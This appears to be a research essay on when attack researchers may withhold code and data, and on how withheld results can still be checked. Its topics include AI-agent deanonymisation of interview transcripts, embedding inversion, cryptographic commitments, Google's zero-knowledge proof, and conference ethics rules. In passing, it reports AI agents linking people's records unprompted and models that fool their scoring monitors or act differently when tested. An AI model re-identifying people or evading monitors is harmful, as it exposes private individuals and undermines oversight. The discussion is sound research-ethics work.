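Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. With the data still public, Li could protect the participants only by withholding details of the method.

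The three papers do not show that withholding code is an established custom. Narayanan and Shmatikov faced much the same problem as the 2026 team, with personal data already public, and they published their method in full. Their attack needed a programmer and structured data, while the newer ones work on ordinary writing and need less skill. This change in the attacks, rather than precedent, is a good reason to be more careful now.

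### Later studies and attempts to rebuild the attack

Researchers continue to make different choices about what to withhold. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied services that hide a user's identity from an AI company but pass on the text of their prompts. Using embeddings of a collection of people's past conversations, they linked at least one anonymised conversation to its author for about 50% to 75% of users in one dataset and up to 10% in another. The attack wrongly treated 10% of people outside the collection as if they were in it. The paper links to a public code repository.

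Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) released the code for a benchmark of invented records in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. Each test has two tables of ten people, with one person in both, and measures whether an AI agent connects that person's two records. Claude 4.5 did so in up to 16 of 20 cases even when the user asked only for an ordinary analysis. An instruction to protect privacy nearly eliminated the links. But when the user named a target, the instruction also cut the model's success at the legitimate part of the task from 99% to 45%.

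Other researchers can use such a benchmark to test defences without endangering anyone. It can't replace the withheld datasets, because finding one person among ten tidy records is much easier than finding one among 89,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues say it is unclear how to make realistic synthetic data for this purpose. Ko and colleagues also attacked the Anthropic interviews and identified six scientists, but withheld their identities and the evidence linking them to the interviews.

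In October 2026, *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. Its first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them. Only 61 of these candidates were named individuals, and these matches still needed checking. Nearly all the rest led back to the dataset itself. At least three teams had therefore repeated some form of Li's attack within about ten months, without the prompts that Li withheld. This supports the claim that skilled people can work out the method on their own, but it doesn't show whether unskilled people can.

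Nobody appears to have published a verified rebuild of the full matching pipeline. In May 2026, the page for Lermen and colleagues' paper on OpenTrain, a site that matches papers with code, listed one unnamed repository with 20 stars, last updated on 6 May. OpenTrain had matched it only by the paper's identification number, which could appear in a reading list or a defensive tool as easily as in a working copy of the attack. OpenTrain also reported that there was no verified, maintained implementation. An attacker who rebuilt the pipeline would have little reason to publish it, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that nobody has one.

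## Letting others check a result whose artefacts are withheld

Readers who cannot run an attack cannot check whether its reported result is correct. If a team reports that it identified two thirds of its targets but withholds the code, the data and the names, a bug in its scoring could have inflated that figure without readers being able to detect it. Most such mistakes are honest, but a team that knows its evidence is weak can also claim that the evidence is too dangerous to release, and reviewers who have not seen it will struggle to object.

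*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity" if no procedure governs it. It proposes that a small committee, with at least one member from outside the study, approve each restriction. The members would sign a public log listing the kinds of artefact withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. The log would make it harder for researchers to invent a danger as an excuse for withholding artefacts, but it can't show that their result is right.

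Withholding artefacts can leave readers unable to judge a result, even when there are good reasons for secrecy. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, it described some spectacular software flaws that the model had found. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie, called this a "highlight reel". Outsiders couldn't tell whether the examples were typical because they didn't know how often the model had raised false alarms.

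By November, Anthropic had reported that six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws its models found, and had confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. This is good evidence that the successes were not rare. But Anthropic hired the firms and gives priority to the most serious flaws, so the rate among the other 31,590 candidates could be quite different.

### Ways to check without a release

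| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for reviewers | The artefact exists and appears to match the paper | Mistakes that a few busy people overlook |
| Independent auditor | A specialist tested the claim and agreed with it | Whether the auditor had enough access, and depends on the team for money |
| Synthetic or harmless stand-in | The method works on material that anyone can use | Whether it works as well on the real material |
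| Rerun by a second team in a secure environment | The same figures come out again on the real material | Errors that both runs share |
| Cryptographic commitment | The team had this exact file by a certain date | Whether the file supports the claim |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely worded statement about a hidden file is true | Anything the statement does not cover, and flaws in the checking software |

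The simplest method is to give reviewers confidential access to the artefacts, which USENIX already allows in some cases. However, readers learn only the verdict, so they have to trust reviewers whose names they usually don't know.

An auditor can spend longer and may know the subject better, but needs adequate access. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, compares withholding code with giving a safety evaluator only brief access to a model's outputs. Both prevent an independent check, and the survey cites an argument that limited access makes evaluators miss more problems. An audit report should therefore state what the auditor could access and for how long. Occasionally the best auditor is the company whose models were attacked, as when OpenAI confirmed the parameters Carlini and colleagues had extracted from its models.

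A public stand-in for withheld data lets anyone help check a result. For example, a team that attacked embeddings of hospital notes could write 1,000 invented notes, run the same attack on both sets and publish the invented ones. If the attack recovered 47% of the real notes and 45% of the invented ones, outsiders could verify the 45%. They would still have to trust the team's 47%, but they would be suspicious if the figure for the real notes were far from 45%.

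To verify the 47% itself, a second team has to work with the real notes, in a secure environment where it can run programs but can't take copies away. The team would learn little from rerunning the original code. The benchmark that Shaw criticised, for example, would have produced the same inflated success rate every time, because the error was in the scoring. The second team should at least write its own scoring program, and ideally rebuild the attack from the paper's description.

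*Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine learning results, suggests a less demanding minimum for studies that cannot release their code, data or models, in which others check the experiment logs and the evaluation of the metrics. In a deanonymisation study, for example, the team could publish a confidence score for each unnamed target and whether the match was correct, so that readers could recompute precision and recall. This would reveal arithmetic mistakes, but readers still couldn't check whether the matches had been labelled correctly.

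A cryptographic commitment lets a team show later that a withheld file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. The team runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file that produces the same string, so when the team releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the original. If the contents are short or predictable, outsiders could hash their guesses and look for a match, so the team should add a long random string to the file before hashing.

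Anthropic publishes hashes for the software flaws it finds in a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. The name of the affected project appears when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay visible. Otherwise, a team could publish hashes for ten conflicting findings and reveal only the one that proved correct. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A team that expects a dispute over who found a result first should deposit its hash with an outside archive that records the date.

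### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A commitment doesn't show that the hidden file works as claimed until somebody reveals the file. A zero-knowledge proof can show this immediately, because it proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google Quantum AI used one in March 2026 when it announced a way of attacking elliptic-curve cryptography that needs fewer resources than earlier methods. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, encrypted messages and most cryptocurrencies.

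The attack needs a quantum computer much larger than any that exists, so defenders mainly want to know how large. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would perform.

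Google's researchers had published their earlier circuits in full. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that they withheld the new ones to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. Publishing an estimate without support could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The proof was meant to let readers trust the estimates without seeing the circuits.

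It concerns one step of the attack, called point addition, which combines two points on the curve and accounts for most of the cost. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and does the following:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it as a commitment.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that the team can't pick easy ones.
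3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
4. It counts the qubits and operations, and checks that they are within the stated limits.

Google ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a short proof that a program ran correctly on an input the proof does not reveal. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer.

The tests don't show that the circuit is always right, but the attack tolerates a few errors. If the circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most:

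**(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰**

Babbush and colleagues then calculated the cost of the whole attack from the cost of one addition. The most expensive operations are Toffoli gates, which largely determine the running time. The attack uses 28 additions, each with some table lookups:

**gates for the attack = (gates per addition + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28**

It also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition does.

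| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: qubits for one addition | At most 1,175 | At most 1,425 |
| Proved: Toffoli gates for one addition | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.1 million |
| Calculated: qubits for the attack | 1,191 | 1,441 |
| Calculated: Toffoli gates for the attack | 81.1 million | 64.3 million |
| Announced limits for the attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

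These are logical qubits, each made up of many physical ones. The paper's introduction describes the proof as covering circuits for the whole attack, but the formal statements in its appendix cover only point addition. The step from one addition to the attack is standard, and experts can check it. The estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of about nine minutes are less certain because they depend on assumptions about future hardware, which this kind of proof cannot verify.

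The circuits stayed secret. The proof revealed their general type and two common techniques, but earlier work had already used all of these. Outsiders could still check far more than they could with the cryptography statement of December 2026, which named no algorithm.

### How the proof and the secret held up

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the forged proof, which claims a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. No real circuit for the task could work without Toffoli gates, but Google's original verification code accepted the proof. The mathematics of the proof worked as intended and showed that Google's program had run and approved a circuit. However, the program contained errors that let it approve an invalid circuit and undercount the resources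 it used. Google corrected the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

The virtual machine can also contain flaws. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in these virtual machines, and the maintainers confirmed and patched them all. As Trail of Bits points out, a proof of this kind requires readers to trust programmers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published its checking program with good documentation, so a team that withholds everything else should still publish the checker.

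About two months after Google withheld its circuit, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave an open design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July, more than 100 participants in an open competition, working with AI agents, had produced a circuit whose qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's. The competition's benchmark makes the task somewhat easier, but a version closer to the real attack also used fewer qubits and gates than Google's. Anyone can inspect these circuits, so they now support Google's estimate better than the proof does.

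In April, Aaronson doubted in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the secret would last, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement and co-wrote the Google paper, agrees. He writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the announcement attracted many more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The team's earlier papers also contained the main ideas. A violent attacker can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney enjoyed the experiment but concludes that researchers should publish openly.

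Like other arguments for openness, his case applies less well to private records, but it is also harder to prove anything about them. A program can count how many texts a secret inversion model recovers from public test vectors, so the team could in principle prove the recovery rate. But the proof would have to cover every step of the computation, which takes a lot of computing for a large neural network. The results of a deanonymisation study would be even harder to prove, because its agents search a web that changes daily and no program can check whether a secret list of correct identities is genuine.

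### A three-tier proposal for NeurIPS

When a claim can't be reduced to a program, someone has to examine the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026) propose how NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, could arrange this. Their proposal covers claims that a highly capable AI model is safe enough, such as claims that it falls below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Most privacy attacks fall outside the proposal, but checking them poses the same difficulty.

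They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". A paper on image recognition usually comes with code, a trained model and a fixed test set, but a report that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may consist of a paragraph of prose, with no test protocol and no reason for the chosen threshold. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored 40 out of 100 on average and none adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. They also cite research showing that published attack success rates often aren't comparable, and that some models can fool the automated monitors used to score them.

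This evidence is stronger support for checking safety claims than for an inversion. The index measures companies' general openness, and the ranking of claims by reproducibility is the team's judgement rather than a count of papers. Mythos Preview does fit the diagnosis. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside institutes evaluated the model, but important parts of the assessment remain redacted.

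Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in the paper, the artefacts needed to evaluate it and the tier they want. They would also state the exact model version they tested, the setting and the uncertainty.

| Tier | When it applies | Evidence required | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk to security, privacy or the law | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, model version and instructions for a rerun | Full ordinary conclusions |
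| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong conclusions, with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and why neither other tier is possible | Context only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

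The restricted tier is the most original part. It lets authors keep everything secret if they weaken the claim to match what readers can see. A paper whose main result depends on a restricted claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with three claims about an invented model trained to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first claim is that refusals on a public set of dangerous prompts rose from 71% to 94%. Anyone can rerun this test, so the claim is public. The second is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. This claim is controlled, and a panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules, the individual scores and access to the model. The third is that 90 days of monitoring after release found no escalation of incidents. The monitoring data can't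 be shared, so this claim is restricted and can't justify the release.

The panel finds the claim about the threshold adequately supported, with three reservations. The AI model that scored the answers gave a different score from most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200. Nobody tested the evaluated model as an agent with tools, or checked whether it behaved differently because it detected the test. If the scoring error rate were the same across all 2,400 prompts, about 190 scores would be wrong, which might be enough to move a borderline model across the threshold. Readers can know to ask about this only because the panel's statement is public.

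The same division would work for an attack study. Elaasar and Lopes's code would go in the public tier and their inversion models in the controlled one, where a panel could run them on the test texts. A team that refused even controlled access could still report its success rate, but it shouldn't use that figure to recommend changing the law.

### Objections to the tiers

The most practical objection is the workload, because Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the panel to spend 40 to 60 hours on each controlled submission. They therefore limit the first trial to five papers a year; 100 papers would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours. They suggest giving less hazardous artefacts to a single reviewer and sending some papers to outside organisations. Their estimate seems to allow time for inspecting the evidence but not for repeating a long experiment, so a "confidentially reviewed" result would not necessarily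 have been reproduced.

A body that collects dangerous artefacts becomes a target for theft. Under the proposal, the files would therefore stay with organisations that already handle sensitive material, such as national AI safety institutes or the evaluation group METR. Reviewers would work on the host's systems, which would log their access, and they could not keep copies. This spreads the risk among several hosts but doesn't remove it. Panel members could also have close ties to the companies they judge, because few people have the necessary expertise. Members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the authors' organisation in the past two. The panel would not see the authors' names, but it could probably recognise a well-known company's model from the model's answers.

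Vishwarupe and colleagues do not directly address whether the rules would favour large laboratories. A company has lawyers to negotiate a confidentiality agreement and engineers to prepare a secure copy, while a doctoral student may have neither. But a student testing an open model can often publish everything, and companies hold most of the evidence that would need controlled review. The conference could reduce students' disadvantage by offering a standard agreement and technical help.

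Authors might also choose a tier to suit themselves, for example by calling ordinary prompts dangerous to avoid releasing them. Reviewers would check the choice, and the panel could move artefacts to the public tier. If authors refused to release them, the conference would weaken the claim in its published assessment and label the paper accordingly. It could also reject the paper if they had claimed danger in bad faith. These penalties apply only to the paper, so a company could still report bare test scores at NeurIPS and announce on its own website that the scores show its model is safe.

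## Meeting conference rules on ethics and open science

The three-tier system for NeurIPS is only a proposal, so for now a team has to defend any withheld artefact under existing rules, which differ between conferences and change from year to year. USENIX Security and ACM CCS ask authors to list what they won't share and explain why. NeurIPS and the main language technology conferences use checklists with short answers, which a team can complete without saying much about its attack code.

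### Three editions of USENIX Security

The USENIX Security Symposium is one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security. In 2025 its organisers introduced an open-science policy under which authors share their artefacts by default, and made a discussion of ethics compulsory. Many authors were unprepared. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the organisers rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked an ethics section.

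For 2026, USENIX required authors to share their artefacts when they submitted a paper, so that reviewers could use them to judge the work. Authors listed the artefacts in an appendix and had to explain there why they could not share any others. The call gave three examples of good reasons: a restrictive licence, possible harm to the people studied, and the risk that attackers would use a method before defences were in place.

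The last reason applies better to software flaws than to embedding inversion or deanonymisation, which may never have a complete defence. A team could still argue that its attack is too dangerous to share, since the list was not exhaustive, but it should then say what would have to change before it released the code.

If reviewers disagreed with an explanation for withholding artefacts, the authors had to provide them or lose their place at the conference. USENIX listed interview transcripts and exploits for undisclosed flaws as examples of what authors might reasonably withhold. Authors had to put everything else in a permanent archive, not on GitHub, and would lose their acceptance if they later restricted access to harmless files.

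After acceptance, authors can ask the artefact evaluation committee to check that their artefacts work and reproduce the results, even for files that the public will never see. At least two committee members examine each submission in confidence. A team that withholds an attack model could therefore still earn a badge showing that outsiders had reproduced its results.

The ethics appendix remained compulsory in 2026. Authors had to identify everyone the study might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. USENIX did not treat approval from a university ethics board as enough, because such boards may not understand security research. Citing an earlier study that did the same thing was not enough either. By that standard, the precedents that Lermen and colleagues cited for withholding their deanonymisation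 code would do little to justify the decision, and their case would depend on the lack of a defence.

Under the guidelines, researchers should also report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and state whom they told and what happened. If they have told nobody by the time they submit, reviewers may reject the paper unless the authors show that waiting was better for users. USENIX had the same expectation in 2025. Nasr and colleagues, who told OpenAI about their ChatGPT attack 50 days after discovering it, would have needed to explain that interval. Anonymous review does not justify a delay, because authors may contact vendors during review.

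Warning the affected company before peer review also spares reviewers a dilemma. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* discusses an imagined reviewer who learns from a confidential manuscript about a severe flaw in software that their own employer supports. The reviewer must either break confidentiality or leave users exposed.

USENIX has become more flexible about studies that breach a company's terms of service. In 2025 authors had to justify the breach in the paper. In 2026 they still had to weigh the risks, but the organisers accepted that authors might leave out some or all of the details. This makes sense, because authors who justify a breach in the paper are publicly admitting to it.

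The preliminary call for 2027 relaxes the ethics rules further. USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, because it expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science appendix is still required. Papers for the second cycle are due on 26 January 2027, and authors then have three days to finish uploading their artefacts.

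The most important change for 2027 concerns artefacts that will never become public. Authors should still submit them for review "if at all possible", and only the assigned reviewers may see them. In 2026, the risk of misuse could justify withholding an artefact from reviewers as well as the public. The 2027 call lists that risk as a reason to withhold an artefact from the public, but its examples of reasons to withhold one from reviewers are non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints. This distinction is sensible because sharing an artefact with a few reviewers who have promised confidentiality is much less dangerous than letting anyone download it.

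Confidential submission still carries some risk. Authors must use anonymous links without tracking, which protects reviewers' identities but prevents authors from telling whether anyone else has opened the files. A team with a dangerous tool could ask the chairs whether it may encrypt the file and put the password in the submission. A team with hospital or genomic records may not be able to submit them, because a conference's promise of confidentiality does not make its reviewers approved users of the data.

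USENIX also lets authors delay the paper itself. Papers from the first 2027 cycle will normally appear after the January deadline for final versions, but authors can request an embargo until the symposium opens on 11 August. This could give a vendor almost seven more months.

The 2027 call excludes papers that replicate earlier results, which the 2026 call invited. This works against verification because a researcher who independently rebuilds somebody else's attack has one fewer place to publish the result, even though reviewers will see more of the original artefacts.

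### The other leading security conferences

ACM CCS, another of the four, also required an open-science appendix in 2026. Authors had to justify anything they could not share, and the organisers encouraged them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions so that reviewers could still assess the method. A team with private text, for example, could submit embeddings of invented messages. Only papers that raised ethical concerns, such as those involving user data or vulnerabilities in real systems, needed an ethics section. For detailed guidance, ACM CCS referred authors to the 2026 USENIX guidelines.

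The remaining two are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) compared all four conferences' 2024 calls for papers. IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX gave detailed guidance on ethics and stated what they expected of authors who found vulnerabilities, while ACM CCS gave very little guidance. None of the four required every paper to discuss ethics that year.

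As of early 2026, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX also had research ethics committees, according to Hantke and colleagues. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission system. The committee can only make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. They sometimes publish a paper with a statement about its ethics. ACM CCS leaves ethics questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

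A team that withholds artefacts may have to satisfy both the reviewers, who could ask for more openness so that they can check the results, and the ethics committee, which could ask for more restraint. An explanation that covers both verification and harm should save the team from arguing with each group separately.

### Checklists at ACL and NeurIPS

Authors who submit to the main language technology conferences fill in a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They state whether they discussed the risks of their work, including dual use, and whether their use of existing data matches its intended purpose. They also state how they checked their data for information that identifies people. Under the checklist's guidance, derivatives of data obtained for research should not be used outside research, and embeddings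 seem to count as derivatives.

Authors can answer "no" to any question on the Responsible NLP Checklist if they explain why. None of the questions asks whether they released their code, so a team can withhold an attack tool without defending the decision on the form. Any explanations the team does give are likely to be public, because accepted papers have included their completed checklists as appendices since EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Authors should make sure their answers don't reveal what they are withholding.

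Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results and enable outsiders to examine the artefacts they release. But if they release a model with a high risk of misuse, they should control how people use it, for example by requiring users to accept a code of conduct.

Under the code, authors who expose a security vulnerability should also follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This is simple when there is one owner with a reasonable policy. If the owner's policy forbids publication without its consent, a literal reading of the code would let the company decide when the paper appears. The code gives no procedure for a flaw that affects several companies with different deadlines, or one in an algorithm that nobody owns. In those cases, a team could follow its own published policy and tell reviewers where it differs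 from any owner's policy.

NeurIPS turns these principles into a checklist of 16 questions, and rejects papers that leave the checklist out. Four of the questions matter most for withholding. The version that NeurIPS published for 2026 treats them as follows:

- **Question 4, reproducibility.** Reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" from a paper with experiments. Authors need to offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, but this can be a detailed description or access for registered users.
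- **Question 5, open access to data and code.** "No" is acceptable. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open benchmark.
- **Question 10, broader impacts.** Authors discuss possible harms, including intentional misuse. They may also describe ways to reduce them, such as restricted release or publishing a defence with an attack.
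- **Question 11, safeguards.** Authors describe their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

Reviewers can flag a paper that may violate the code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on it but cannot reject it, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. The NeurIPS handbook also allows the conference to revoke a paper's publication status later. The handbook gives sensitive code some protection too, because reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and may not give it to any language model that the conference has not approved.

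The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets is stricter about openness. Authors who contribute a dataset must make it available. Since May, NeurIPS (2026) has also required them to describe the dataset's limitations and intended use in a standard machine-readable file. A team that plans to withhold its dataset should probably submit to the main track.

| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Sharing artefacts | Withholding artefacts |
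|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | At submission, then publicly | Reviewers must accept the reasons |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Within three days of submission, then publicly | Reasons required, with confidential submission where possible |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises concerns | During review | Reasons required, with partial or synthetic substitutes encouraged |
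| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Short answers on a checklist | Encouraged | Allowed, but others need some way to check the results |
| ACL Rolling Review | Short answers on a checklist | No question about releasing code | No explanation required on the form |

Other machine learning conferences that publish attack research, such as ICML, ICLR and SaTML, set their own rules. A team should read the current call for papers before starting experiments, because some obligations, such as early notification, are hard to meet afterwards.

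### An attack paper that answers "not applicable"

The wording of question 11 can lead authors to skip over attack code. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) is about membership inference attacks on a model's training data. The strongest attacks involve training many "shadow models", some with a particular record and some without it, to learn how the record's presence changes a model's behaviour. This takes a lot of computation, so Dorseuil and colleagues looked for a way to identify the most exposed records from a single trained model.

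They first worked out the answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. A model usually makes a smaller error on a record it has trained on, and attackers exploit the difference. For large datasets, the expected difference in squared error is approximately:

**difference ≈ 2ε²h ÷ (n − p)**

Here ε is how far the record lies from the true relationship, *h* measures how unusual its features are, *n* is the number of records and *p* is the number of quantities the model fits. If one record has twice the ε and twice the *h* of another, the difference is eight times as large. The most exposed people are therefore both unusual and hard to predict. Dorseuil and colleagues applied the same idea to the last layer of neural networks and compared their score with the results of attacks that used 200 shadow models. Their score identified the highest-risk records better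 than simpler scores did.

They released scripts for training the models, running the attacks and computing the score. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "not applicable" to question 11, explaining that they had released no generative models, scraped datasets or other artefacts with a high risk of misuse. They added that their scripts ran on public benchmark datasets. Under question 10, they argued that the new score could not directly serve as an attack, because computing it requires the full training dataset.

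The answer is defensible. Anybody who holds the full training dataset can look up whether a record is in it, and the attacks in the study came from earlier papers, so the marginal risk is probably low. But the argument about the training dataset applies only to the new score, not to the attack scripts published with it.

The bigger problem is that question 11 covers only data and models, so a team releasing the first practical tool for re-identifying patients could also answer "not applicable" in good faith. NeurIPS could fix this by adding attack code to its examples. Until then, the team can still mention the tool under that question and say how much it would help someone who wanted to misuse it.

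### What authors report about disclosure and harm

Two studies counted what authors write in their papers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* searched for terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion" and examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. Sri Ramulu and colleagues assessed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers.

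None of the 80 language technology papers reported coordinated disclosure. Many of them attacked old models such as BERT, or models the authors had trained themselves, so it was often unclear whom to warn. But papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. In the larger sample, 257 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others had no vulnerability to report, so the 22% is not a compliance rate.

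In the two samples, 41 of the 80 language technology papers and 839 of the 1,154 security papers (73%) did not discuss ethics. Many of these security papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, and may have had little to discuss. Only 159 of the 1,154 security papers (14%) weighed risks against benefits, the comparison that a release decision depends on.

Authors were far more likely to discuss ethics in security papers with human subjects. They did so in 102 of 116 such papers (88%), compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). But whether a study has participants is a poor guide to who could get hurt. A study of embedding inversion may have none and still give an attacker a way to read thousands of strangers' messages.

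The language technology papers also disagreed about what counts as harm. About 37% mentioned possible misuse. Some papers on defences claimed to carry no risk, although one acknowledged that attackers could study its defence to get around it. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends planning how to reduce harm before experiments begin. It praises a team that planted invented private records in its training data so that its attack would not expose anyone's real information.

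The same study classed 36% of the papers as "functionally closed-source", a category that includes papers with no link, a broken link or an empty repository. Some of these authors may have withheld code to prevent misuse, and others may have lost interest after publication, but a reader cannot tell which unless the paper explains.

Hantke and colleagues studied how the conferences have tried to improve research ethics by analysing 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms and interviewing 20 researchers. Half of the interviewees were senior researchers, most of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013, and the other three conferences followed by 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX set up their ethics committees in 2022, after a public dispute over a study that IEEE S&P had accepted. The researchers had submitted deliberately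 flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent.

The interviewees mostly thought that such rules should prevent harm and make researchers think about it. They distinguished harm done during a study from harm caused by publishing it, which matches the separate decisions USENIX asked authors to justify. But they complained that the rules are complicated, differ between conferences and change every year. Several warned that too much regulation would encourage box-ticking, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. USENIX stopped requiring the section after two years, which suggests that its organisers had similar doubts, though they do not say so in the call.

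Hantke and colleagues recommend that the conferences coordinate their ethics policies through a shared body, and have started a public wiki for guidance. A common policy would help teams that withhold artefacts. A rejected paper often goes to another conference within months, and the team may currently have to rewrite its justification each time.

### Why statements are weak evidence of conduct

A paper can omit things that its authors did. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* looked for disclosure partly by searching for words such as "contact" and "communicate", so a team that had warned a company but never mentioned it would count as not having disclosed. Abandoned projects are also missing from the published literature. Several of the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to pursue them, which may be the most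 effective form of harm reduction.

A paper can also make the research sound more ethical than it was. One interviewee said of reviewing, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up", but not whether the authors behaved ethically. Reviewers depend on what the authors tell them, usually after any harm from the experiments has happened. Some interviewees wanted a permanent advisory body that researchers could consult while designing a study, but nobody knew who would pay for it.

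Compulsory ethics statements are even harder to interpret. Hantke and colleagues also searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related vocabulary and found it in 22.3% of those from 2024. They stopped at 2024 because USENIX began requiring a discussion of ethics in 2025. Any later increase could reflect the new rule rather than a change in researchers' behavior.

The studies have weaknesses. Sri Ramulu and colleagues had at least two people code each of the first 460 papers, but only one person coded each of the rest. The lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The researchers who agreed to interviews in either study probably care more about ethics than most researchers do. The 80 papers came only from language technology venues, so they are weak evidence about attack papers at NeurIPS.

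Sri Ramulu and colleagues published their totals, interview guide and coding scheme, but withheld some of their data because they did not want anyone to use it to shame particular researchers. The papers they assessed are public, so others can repeat the count, but cannot easily find out where their judgements differ from the original ones.

A specific statement about disclosure is more useful than a general one, such as that the authors "followed responsible disclosure practices", because it can be checked. If a paper names the company the authors notified and gives the date and the response, the company can contradict it.

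### A model justification for withholding embeddings

The following example and all its figures are invented. In it, a study tested an embedding inversion attack on messages patients sent to a hospital.

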